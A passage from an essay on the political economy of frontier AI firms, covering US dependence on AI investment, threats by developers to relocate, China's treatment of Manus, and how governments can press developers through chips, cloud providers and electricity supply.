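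OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the American banks more than they resemble HSBC. They have foreign customers, but they would struggle to replace the American market, and American companies supply most of their computing power. The World Bank also finds that the number of firms lobbying on AI in the United States has risen rapidly since 2018. Hacker and Pierson's account allows for both kinds of power. Fear of lost investment keeps the most drastic proposals off the agenda, and lobbying affects the details of the rest.

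### How much the US economy depends on AI

The World Bank expected the largest cloud companies to make capital investments worth about 2% of US GDP in 2026. US GDP is more than $30 trillion, so that is over $600 billion, which exceeds the annual output of many countries. Some of this money pays for sites abroad, so the amount spent in the US is lower.

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate was 3.4%, with business investment rising at a rate of 12.7% and spending on information-processing equipment at 37.4%, according to Wiseman's *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). But one quarter is a poor guide to the trend. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, when the AI boom was already well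 under way, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

Estimates of AI's share of growth differ widely because they count different things. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If that applied to the third quarter, it would be about 30% of that quarter's growth. But GDP measures what a country produces, and American companies import many of their chips and computers. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. This puts the net contribution close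 to zero, but the calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which accounts for much of the domestic work.

Neither figure measures what the country would lose if AI investment stopped, because some of the money, workers and materials would go to other uses. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the boom is pulling real resources away from other investment. Businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and spending on structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter. Rainey blames data centres for squeezing out home building, whereas Wiseman blames high mortgage rates. The two explanations overlap if AI borrowing has pushed up interest rates, a common view that Baker doubts.

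A sudden stop in data centre investment would hurt at first, because an electrician who loses work on a site in Virginia cannot start on a block of flats in Ohio the next morning. Officials who face an election soon are likely to give the first months of job losses more weight than the eventual recovery.

### Share prices and tax revenue

AI also supports spending by people with no connection to data centres. Consumption grew at a rate of 3.8% in the third quarter, and Baker attributes much of its strength to stock market gains. Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 added to households' exposure to AI by letting ordinary savers own shares in a frontier developer directly. Many already had an indirect stake through Amazon and Google, which had both invested in the company.

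Suppose households cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. If AI-related shares fell by $10 trillion, consumption would fall by roughly $300 billion, or nearly 1% of GDP. If a single company lost $1 trillion of its value and no others followed, consumption would fall by roughly $30 billion, which the economy could absorb fairly easily.

Much of the AI industry's effect on tax revenue is indirect. Since 2025, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately, so a profitable company that buys $10 billion of chips can cut its federal tax bill that year by about $2.1 billion. At the peak of a building boom, the Treasury may therefore collect little from the profits of the companies doing the building. It collects more from their employees, their suppliers and the shareholders who sell at a gain. Individual income tax brings in about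 half of federal revenue, and corporate income tax about a tenth.

California's government is more exposed to technology share prices than the federal government is. It taxes capital gains as ordinary income and relies heavily on its highest earners, many of whom receive part of their pay in technology shares. State and local governments also give up revenue when they offer tax breaks to attract data centres.

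### Depending on the industry without depending on one firm

Structural power belongs mainly to an industry, and an individual firm cannot always use it. Suppose one developer accounts for $60 billion of the $600 billion of annual investment. If a government drives that developer out and rivals take over two-thirds of its projects, the country loses $20 billion a year. If a new rule makes the entire industry cut its plans by a third, the country loses $200 billion. The government can therefore be much harsher to one developer than to the whole industry.

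In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the government might help guarantee the financing of the company's data centres, then withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout and said that the country had at least five major frontier developers, so others would replace any that failed. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic a few months later is consistent with the view that individual firms are replaceable, since the administration was courting the rest of the industry at the time.

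A government cannot always act against one firm without affecting others. Frontier developers rent much of their computing power, and cloud companies build data centres partly because developers have signed contracts to use them. If OpenAI could not pay, the companies that had built for it and their lenders would suffer. Other developers may also fear that the government will treat them the same way. A firm gains structural power of its own when its failure would spread to other firms, or when it is as large relative to the country's economy as Samsung is in South Korea.

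### China's campaign against its platform companies

From 2020, China's leaders showed that a state can be willing to do serious damage to its most successful companies. In October of that year Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticised the country's financial regulators. On 3 November the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the flotation of Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Ma controlled, two days before trading was due to start. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion, which would have been a world record.

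The campaign soon widened. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for abusing its dominant position. Officials began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi within days of its New York listing, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Alibaba's shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between October 2020 and October 2022, which cost its owners hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the amount of the fine.

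The Chinese government changed its tone in March 2022, when a committee under Vice-Premier Liu He promised to support markets and soon finish the regulatory campaign against technology companies. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares rose 22% in a day. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about $1 billion, which investors took as a sign that the campaign was over. In February 2025 Xi Jinping publicly met Jack Ma and other technology executives, and a week later Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (around $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years.

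The timing suggests that economic weakness helped persuade Beijing to ease its campaign against technology companies. China's economy grew by more than 8% in 2021, at the height of the campaign, and leaders could feel that it was strong enough to withstand the disruption. In 2022 it grew by only about 3%, far below the target of around 5.5%, and leaders needed anything that would raise confidence. But lockdowns and a property slump caused much of the slowdown that year, so the campaign's effect on growth is hard to isolate. Regulators had also obtained much of what they wanted. Ant had agreed to restructure under closer supervision, and Ma gave up control of it in January 2023. By 2025, competition with the United States over AI gave Beijing a further reason to want strong technology companies.

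The costs to investment probably influenced when the campaign ended and how warmly leaders treated the companies afterwards. Little evidence suggests that those costs made the state give back the control it had gained. Structural power works through leaders' beliefs about investment, and outsiders do not know what Chinese leaders believed.

It also worked slowly. Sixteen months passed between the suspension of Ant's flotation and Liu's promise. Alibaba's large profits sustained it in the meantime, but an AI developer that must keep raising money to pay for computing power might not last that long.

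An American administration would find it harder to hold out against investors than China's government, which controls the largest banks, restricts the movement of money abroad and does not face competitive elections. Block's essay describes democracies gaining similar freedom from investors during a major war, when governments control capital flows, military production keeps the economy going, and companies fear seeming unpatriotic. If Washington came to treat AI as a wartime mobilisation, its dependence on business confidence could weaken even as its need for the technology grew.

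### What a fall in AI investment would do

A threat to stop investing is strongest during a boom, when companies have a lot of investment to withdraw. After a crash, AI companies would already have cancelled their projects and might be asking for help. Block's reasoning about depressions implies that officials would then have more freedom to act, at least until investment recovered. Angry shareholders and unemployed builders might also demand action against the companies.

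Yet officials might fear the failure of a weakened firm more than they resented its behaviour. In the earlier Nash example, the firm's payoff fell from 55 to 42.5 when its outside option dropped to 5, as it might if private investors stopped funding it after a crash. But if the firm's collapse would endanger banks or military work, the state's outside option might fall from 20 to 0. The firm would then get 52.5, keeping most of its bargaining power even though it was close to ruin.

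The cause of a fall in investment would matter too. If investment dropped straight after a new law, companies would blame the law and officials would face pressure to repeal it. But if it dropped because customers would not pay enough for AI, relaxing the law would do little to bring it back.

A firm's owners may also have to give up part of it in return for government protection. Intel, the American chipmaker, was losing money and falling behind its competitors when the US government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025, mostly by converting grants it had already promised into a purchase of shares. Intel gained a powerful shareholder with an interest in its survival, but its other owners had to give up part of the company for money it had expected to receive as grants. The owners of a frontier AI firm that needed rescuing while healthy rivals remained could expect to give up at least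 as much.

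## Threats to leave and the choice of where to operate

A government that depends on AI investment has reason to worry that a firm will move that investment elsewhere. Firms have hinted at leaving Europe and California, politicians in Germany and Austria have invited Anthropic to move, and one Chinese start-up has relocated. A threat to leave is credible only if the firm is able to leave and would be better off doing so, and officials believe both.

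### What makes a threat credible

Suppose a firm earns 80 a year under existing rules. A new rule would cut that to 60, and the firm could earn 50 elsewhere after paying the costs of moving. The firm would stay, and a government that knew these numbers could ignore any threat to leave. If the rule cut the firm's earnings to 40, the firm would leave, and the government would have to decide whether the rule was worth the loss. An alternative helps a bargainer only if they would actually take it, as with Muthoo's house seller.

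Officials rarely know a firm's finances, and a firm that is bluffing can make the same threat to leave as one that means it. Officials learn more when a firm does something that would be too expensive for a bluffer, such as leasing a site abroad, transferring senior staff or withdrawing a profitable product.

"Leaving" can also mean several things, with different costs for the firm and different effects on the government's authority.

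| Type of exit | What the firm gives up | What the government still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the headquarters | Local staff and political allies | Any data centres, employees and sales that remain |
| Moving assets | Buildings, grid connections and months of work | Sales in its market, and the export of chips |
| Withholding a product from one market | Revenue from that market | The firm's offices and other products there |
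| Moving to another state in a federation | Local staff, and any tax or power discounts | Sales to the state's residents, while federal law applies as before |

A promise to expand elsewhere is easier to believe than a threat to leave, because the firm does not have to abandon anything. The Dutch chip-machine maker ASML has warned its home government that it might expand elsewhere.

### OpenAI and the European Union

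On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that the company might "cease operating" in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Altman objected to draft wording that could have classed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk" and imposed extra safety requirements on them. He said OpenAI would try to comply but that there were technical limits to what was possible.

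Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, answered the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", as Malay Mail (2023) reported. He also said that rules protecting citizens were not negotiable. On 26 May Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

The threat had lasted two days, and officials had good reason to doubt it. By leaving, OpenAI would have lost a market of about 450 million people to competitors. It had also just made changes to return to Italy. After the Italian data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there, then added privacy notices and age checks and restored access within about a month.

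OpenAI still got much of what it wanted through lobbying. According to documents released by the European Commission and described in Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. That September, the company sent officials a seven-page paper arguing that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. The company also asked them to drop an amendment that would have classed generative AI as high-risk if its output could pass for a person's. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 omitted that amendment and gave developers of large general models a shorter list of duties.

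Parliament voted three weeks after Altman's threat, but the threat probably had little effect on the result. OpenAI had made its case eight months earlier, and Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes. In the week of the threat, Altman told Reuters he had heard that the draft would be "pulled back". OpenAI later cooperated publicly, and it describes itself as the first US-based developer to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026).

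A threat to withhold one product is much more credible than a threat to leave a continent. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU only in July 2023, months after its American release, because the Irish data protection regulator had raised questions. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024 and released it there the following March. Both companies lost some revenue but kept the rest of their European business. Delays like these put some pressure on regulators, because voters notice when they can't use a product that is available in other countries.

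### OpenAI and California

A firm can leave a U.S. state much more easily than it can leave the country, because its staff do not need visas and its chips do not cross a national border. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were, so moving would not exempt a firm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses, so the veto is weak evidence that he acted out of fear that firms would leave.

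The next dispute was over OpenAI's own structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to put a new for-profit company at its centre. Investors had made $19 billion in funding conditional on the change. A coalition of foundations, charities and unions asked California's attorney general to make sure the plan complied with the state's charity law. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving the state if regulators blocked the restructuring (The Decoder, *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*). OpenAI denied having any such plans (Hoodline, *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat*, 2025).

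Moving the headquarters might not have ended the California attorney general's authority. California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, which already included OpenAI's Delaware-incorporated parent. Delaware's attorney general was reviewing the plan too. OpenAI would have had to move its charitable assets as well as its headquarters, probably under the scrutiny of the same officials, while $19 billion in funding was pending.

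The dispute ended on 27 October 2025 with an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring. In return, OpenAI promised to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California and to give 21 days' written notice before moving either. It also accepted regular meetings with the attorney general's office and a safety committee with the power to halt the release of a model. Delaware published its approval the next day, with its own conditions (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

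OpenAI's promise to stay in California is weaker than it looks, because it is subject to the directors' legal duties to the two organisations, and the notice period gives the state time to respond to a move but no explicit veto over it. The state clearly valued the promise even so. The agreement credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits for California. A firm's location can therefore give it some bargaining power even if its threat to leave is doubtful, because the state may make small concessions to remove a small risk of a large loss. The agreement does not show whether California would have demanded more from a company that nobody expected to move.

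### European offers to host Anthropic

During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026, European politicians suggested that the company should leave the United States, though it did not threaten to do so. In March Matthias Mieves, the German Social Democrats' spokesman on digital policy, wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. According to DW's *AI* (2026), he proposed offering Anthropic a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, assembling European investors that would include public pension funds, and guaranteeing the company a long-term partnership with European governments.

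Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, liked Mieves's idea of moving Anthropic but thought it unrealistic. Amazon and Google were among the company's main investors, and it depended on American cloud services and capital markets. Abbou suspected moving would endanger its contracts and funding. He suggested a joint research laboratory in Europe instead, to stop European researchers leaving for American firms. Mieves admitted his plan would probably not work and said he had wanted to provoke a debate.

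Austria made a more official approach in June, after a US export order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's two most advanced models. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, asked the Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union", offering legal certainty, market access and capital. Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* notes that he did not explain how this could happen. He might have meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or only local data storage, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). A subsidiary would not have restored access, because its European staff and customers would still have been foreign nationals under the US order.

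These offers were too vague to improve Anthropic's bargaining position at home. To leave the United States, a frontier developer would need a site with a large power supply, chips to fill it, and investors willing to replace its American funding. Anthropic did not publicly take up either offer.

Europe has more leverage over American AI developers as a market than as a possible new base. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls the proposed relocation unrealistic but notes that these developers count on European revenue to help pay for training and data centres. That gives the EU some influence over them, though the EU cannot release them from a US government order.

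### Manus leaves China

Manus, a start-up from Wuhan and Beijing, moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and closed its Chinese operations. It had become famous that March for an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks such as market research with little supervision. In December it agreed to a sale to Meta for about $2 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Manus's subscriptions had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within eight months, and that its early backers reportedly included the Chinese technology company Tencent.

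In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry opened an investigation into Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. In March officials summoned Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026).

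*China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), by the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, explains why China used its rules on foreign investment and national security to undo the deal. China's controls on technology exports and data transfers could not reverse a change of ownership. Merger law might have done so, but the regulator would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasons. The foreign investment and national security rules let the planning agency act quickly without giving reasons, though China had never before used them to undo a completed deal. The order referred to the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity, which suggests that officials cared about where the technology and people came from, whatever the company's address.

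Meta complied. Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reports that Tencent and two other early investors, ZhenFund and HSG, were among the buyers who took Manus back for $2 billion, and that the American firm Benchmark, its largest shareholder before the sale, did not take part. In June, Manus had been considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). By September it was again operating independently under its founders, according to Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026).

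Beijing had power over Manus even though the company should have been easy to move, as it sold software, had fairly few employees and did not need vast data centres of its own. The government had authority over the founders once they were in China, and over investors with large businesses there. Meta also stood to lose revenue from advertisers in China, which came to more than $18 billion in 2024. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

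However, China let the company leave for Singapore and intervened only after an American buyer appeared. A government may tolerate a firm's move to a neutral country but still refuse to let a buyer from a rival country acquire it, so a frontier developer's choice of destination could matter as much as its decision to leave.

### Why a firm probably cannot leave the United States

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a leading developer from moving abroad and probably would. The argument concerns a firm that wants to escape American authority altogether. Such a firm would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because renting computers abroad from an American cloud company would still give the US government leverage over it.

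The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips, and taking a chip out of the country counts as an export even if its owner does not sell it. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can also declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad and then block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Redwood expects this to cover bank transfers, property deals and the transfer of model weights to a new foreign company. The president can use either power without a vote in Congress, and people who defy the orders risk prison.

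Other companies would also have to obey American law. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States, so they could not help a customer break it. Foreign banks that wanted to keep doing business in America could not help either. A firm that started again abroad would also struggle to buy new chips, because chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, which Washington could threaten to cut off.

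A frontier firm could not leave in secret either. It would need to move millions of chips, along with hundreds or thousands of employees, whereas smugglers move chips in batches of a few thousand. If it left the chips behind and took only the weights, a highly capable model would appear abroad without any visible training run, and investigators could guess where it had come from.

The government can deter a firm from moving without being certain it can stop the move. Suppose staying on unfavorable terms is worth 60 to the firm and a successful move is worth 80, but a failed attempt leaves it with 10 because officials have frozen its accounts and prosecuted its executives. The firm should try only if its chance of success is above 71%, and few boards would be that confident. By Redwood's reasoning, officials can therefore dismiss a threat to relocate, even from a firm that really wants to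 leave.

### Gradual moves, courts and a friendly president

Redwood's argument is most persuasive about a sudden departure. A growing firm could instead shift abroad gradually, without exporting any chip it already uses. If it doubled its computing power every year and put all the new chips overseas, half of its capacity would be abroad after one year, three-quarters after two and seven-eighths after three. The US government has encouraged some foreign construction. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi with the Trump administration's support.

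Redwood expects a gradual move to provoke a backlash as well, and officials could require licences for new chips long before the foreign share reached seven-eighths. The firm would still have American banks, shareholders and executives. But officials would have to notice the move and decide when ordinary expansion had become an attempt to leave. Meanwhile, foreign sites would give the firm somewhere to invest next if relations at home deteriorated, which improves its bargaining position slightly even if its headquarters never moves.

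A firm could also go to court. IEEPA requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and an American company's decision to leave fits that description poorly. The act also bars the president from using it to restrict exports of "informational materials". In September 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception to block a ban on new downloads of TikTok. A developer might argue that model weights are information too, but the exception leaves out some material that other export laws control, and nobody knows how a court would classify weights. The Supreme Court has since ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood considers that ruling of little relevance because a tariff is a tax, unlike an order to stop a transaction.

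Export controls on chips are harder to challenge in court, because Congress exempted them from most of the ordinary procedures for reviewing agency decisions. Even a firm with a good case might lose customers and staff while it waited for a ruling. The courts therefore make it less certain that the government could stop a firm from leaving, but they don't make trying to leave attractive.

The weakest assumption is that a president would use export controls and IEEPA to stop a firm from leaving. Redwood points out that both parties want to preserve America's lead in AI, and that the Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, requiring companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the country. A president who was close to a firm's leaders, or who disliked restrictions on business, might still let the firm leave, but it would have less reason to leave under that president.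 It would gain most by expanding abroad while a friendly president was in office, as insurance against a hostile successor, which again suggests a slow move.

### Competing for data centres

Firms rarely need to threaten to leave to benefit from a choice of location. A firm can keep its headquarters where it is and let governments compete for its next data centre. Political scientists use the term "jurisdictional arbitrage" for placing each activity where the taxes, rules or enforcement suit the firm best.

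In February 2026, India announced an unusually long tax holiday, lasting until 2047, for foreign companies that serve customers around the world from data centres in India. These companies must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, so India keeps some tax on domestic sales while giving up tax on foreign business it might not otherwise have attracted. The tax holiday may subsidise investment that would have come anyway. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all announced multibillion-dollar projects in India in the last three months of 2025, although they may have expected generous treatment.

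How much a government has to offer depends on what the company could get at its next-best site. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $200 million more in Ohio than in Indiana because of a better grid connection, and that Indiana would pay up to $300 million to attract it. Ohio needs to offer just over $100 million to win. If Ohio's officials wrongly think the two sites are equally good, they will offer $300 million, and the company gains an extra $200 million by keeping its preference secret. Companies often negotiate under code names and ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements, which makes such mistakes more likely.

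Tax breaks can still attract investment to the state that offers them. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the state's data-centre tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. The exemption cost $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. But more than 30 states now offer similar tax breaks, and when every state matches the others, companies collect the tax break and build in much the same places as before.

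Offering cheap electricity is riskier, because other customers may have to pay for the new power lines. Where power is scarce, officials can make developers compete for it. In 2025 Ohio's regulators let a large utility charge new data centres for at least 85% of the electricity they had reserved, even if they used less. Developers who had been reserving power in several places then had to decide which sites they wanted.

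### The contest over federal override

AI companies are subject to a state's rules on what they sell there, wherever they build it. A developer could withhold its model from California, but it would lose one of the world's richest markets, and making a separate model for each state would be expensive. California's rules can therefore affect products everywhere.

Many in the industry have asked Congress to override state AI laws instead. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters said that start-ups could not comply with fifty sets of rules and that the resulting delay would help China. Opponents replied that Congress had no national standard ready to replace the state laws. Many Republican state officials joined Democrats in defending the states' right to legislate, and on 1 July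 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The companies disagreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt and that Congress should first require developers to disclose how they test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, a California law that Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, far less than SB 1047 would have required.

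After Congress refused to block state AI laws, President Trump tried to do so by executive order. In December 2025 he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needed to win in court, persuade Congress or make states fear for their funding.

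Federal override is also risky for the companies. A national law with light duties would free them from the strictest states and leave them only one government to lobby. A strict national law would be harder to escape than any state law, as American employers found in the 1930s when social policy moved to Washington. The companies' support for override makes most sense if they expect to keep their influence in Congress and the White House for as long as the law lasts.

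## Who controls chips, data centres and electricity

A firm that left the United States would have to find chips, data centres and electricity elsewhere, but even at home it depends on other companies for most of these. A frontier model needs a chip designer, a chip manufacturer, a data-centre owner and an electricity supplier. Any of them can stop supplying the firm, and a government can sometimes force them to. The leverage this creates depends on how soon the loss would affect the firm and how long it would take to find a replacement.

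### From chip design to the finished model

| Link in the chain | Who can stop supply | When the effect starts | What a replacement takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google or Amazon; the US government for exports | At the next delivery | Another company's chips, and software adapted to them |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC, its suppliers, or the governments over them | Months later, as stocks run out | New factories, which take years |
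| Data centre | The cloud company or landlord | At once, or after a notice period | Spare capacity elsewhere, often ordered a year ahead |
| Electricity | The utility, grid operator or regulators | Within minutes at a working site | On-site generators or another site |
| Finished model | The firm that runs it | At once | A rival's model |

Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. A developer can switch from one designer's chips to another's, but not quickly. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, and the software that spreads work among them took "years of significant investment", according to its share prospectus (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up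 to $567 billion on compute*).

Stopping chip deliveries puts pressure on a firm slowly, because the chips it already uses keep working. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. A firm that got no new chips for a year would end it with a quarter of the computing power of a rival that started level and grew at that rate. That would seriously damage the firm, but it would have months to negotiate or go to court. A firm that lost its electricity or its rented computers might have to shut down its products the same day.

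### Where the computing power is and who owns it

About 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

A government has authority over the chips located in its territory, but it has to press the company that owns them. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power (Epoch AI). OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the computing power they used. The table gives each developer's capacity as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

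| Developer | Estimated capacity, December 2025 | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be between 1.0 and 2.5 million. Together the five used about 6.1 million, just over a third of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. A developer that lost its supplier could try to outbid other users for some of the rest, but it would pay heavily for capacity at short notice.

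An AI firm whose name is on a large data centre may not own it. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana first, at about 1,037 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Amazon owns the site and Anthropic is the tenant. At OpenAI's Stargate site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI will use, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The second and third largest sites are Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should overtake them all by 2028, with about 2,263 megawatts.

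### Pressing a developer through its cloud provider

On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic (CBS News). Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia supply the military and had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so the ban could have been disastrous for the company, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out. If these companies and Google had fully complied, Anthropic would have lost most of the computers it used to train and run its Claude models, without officials seizing anything it owned.

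The formal notice that followed was much narrower. According to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, it covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects (Fortune, 2026). *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon also kept Claude available for non-defence work. Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, said it would follow the government's direction and look for other suppliers. It did not depend on any single model, so complying caused it little disruption.

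The cloud companies had much more to lose by dropping Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion over several years, whereas Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone. This comparison understates the government's influence, because the companies also have other federal contracts and depend on its decisions about mergers, antitrust cases and chip exports. But it suggests that officials cannot count on a cloud company to drop a large customer when the demand has a weak legal basis, though a clearly lawful order would be harder to resist.

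Renting from several cloud companies protects Anthropic against a dispute with any one of them, but much less against the US government, which has authority over all the large ones.

### A supplier that can leave in 90 days

Anthropic also rents computers from SpaceX, a competitor in AI and a major government contractor. In May 2026 it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at SpaceX's two Colossus sites, and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice (SpaceX prospectus, quoted in Willison, 2026). Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies later enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, under two agreements. Neither side can give notice on the first before January 2027 or on the second before March (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

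Anthropic usually buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available. If SpaceX gave 90 days' notice and Anthropic had no replacement on order, it could face a gap of 9 to 15 months. Anthropic has other capacity on order, but *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the SpaceX computers could become unavailable before the replacements arrive. Another $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate.

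A government that wanted to hurt Anthropic could ask SpaceX to end a contract with the company, without imposing a formal sanction. But SpaceX would probably want a lot in return, because it would give up about $37 billion a year at full delivery, and Anthropic is reportedly its largest customer.

### Owning chips and sites

Developers that own their computers, as Google and SpaceX do, don't need a cloud provider's consent to train their models. The state has to act against them directly, which is more visible and easier to challenge in court. But they also have more assets within the state's reach. When xAI built the first Colossus site in Memphis, it brought in gas turbines to avoid waiting for a full grid connection, and ran them before it had an air permit. It needed the county's consent to keep running them, and the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025.

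Anthropic is moving partway toward ownership. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and puts them in dedicated buildings that partners run for it. Forlini reports that rent on these leases totals $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. A cloud company would find it harder to cut off this capacity or reserve it for its own models, but Anthropic would still depend on its landlords and on the companies that own the chips.

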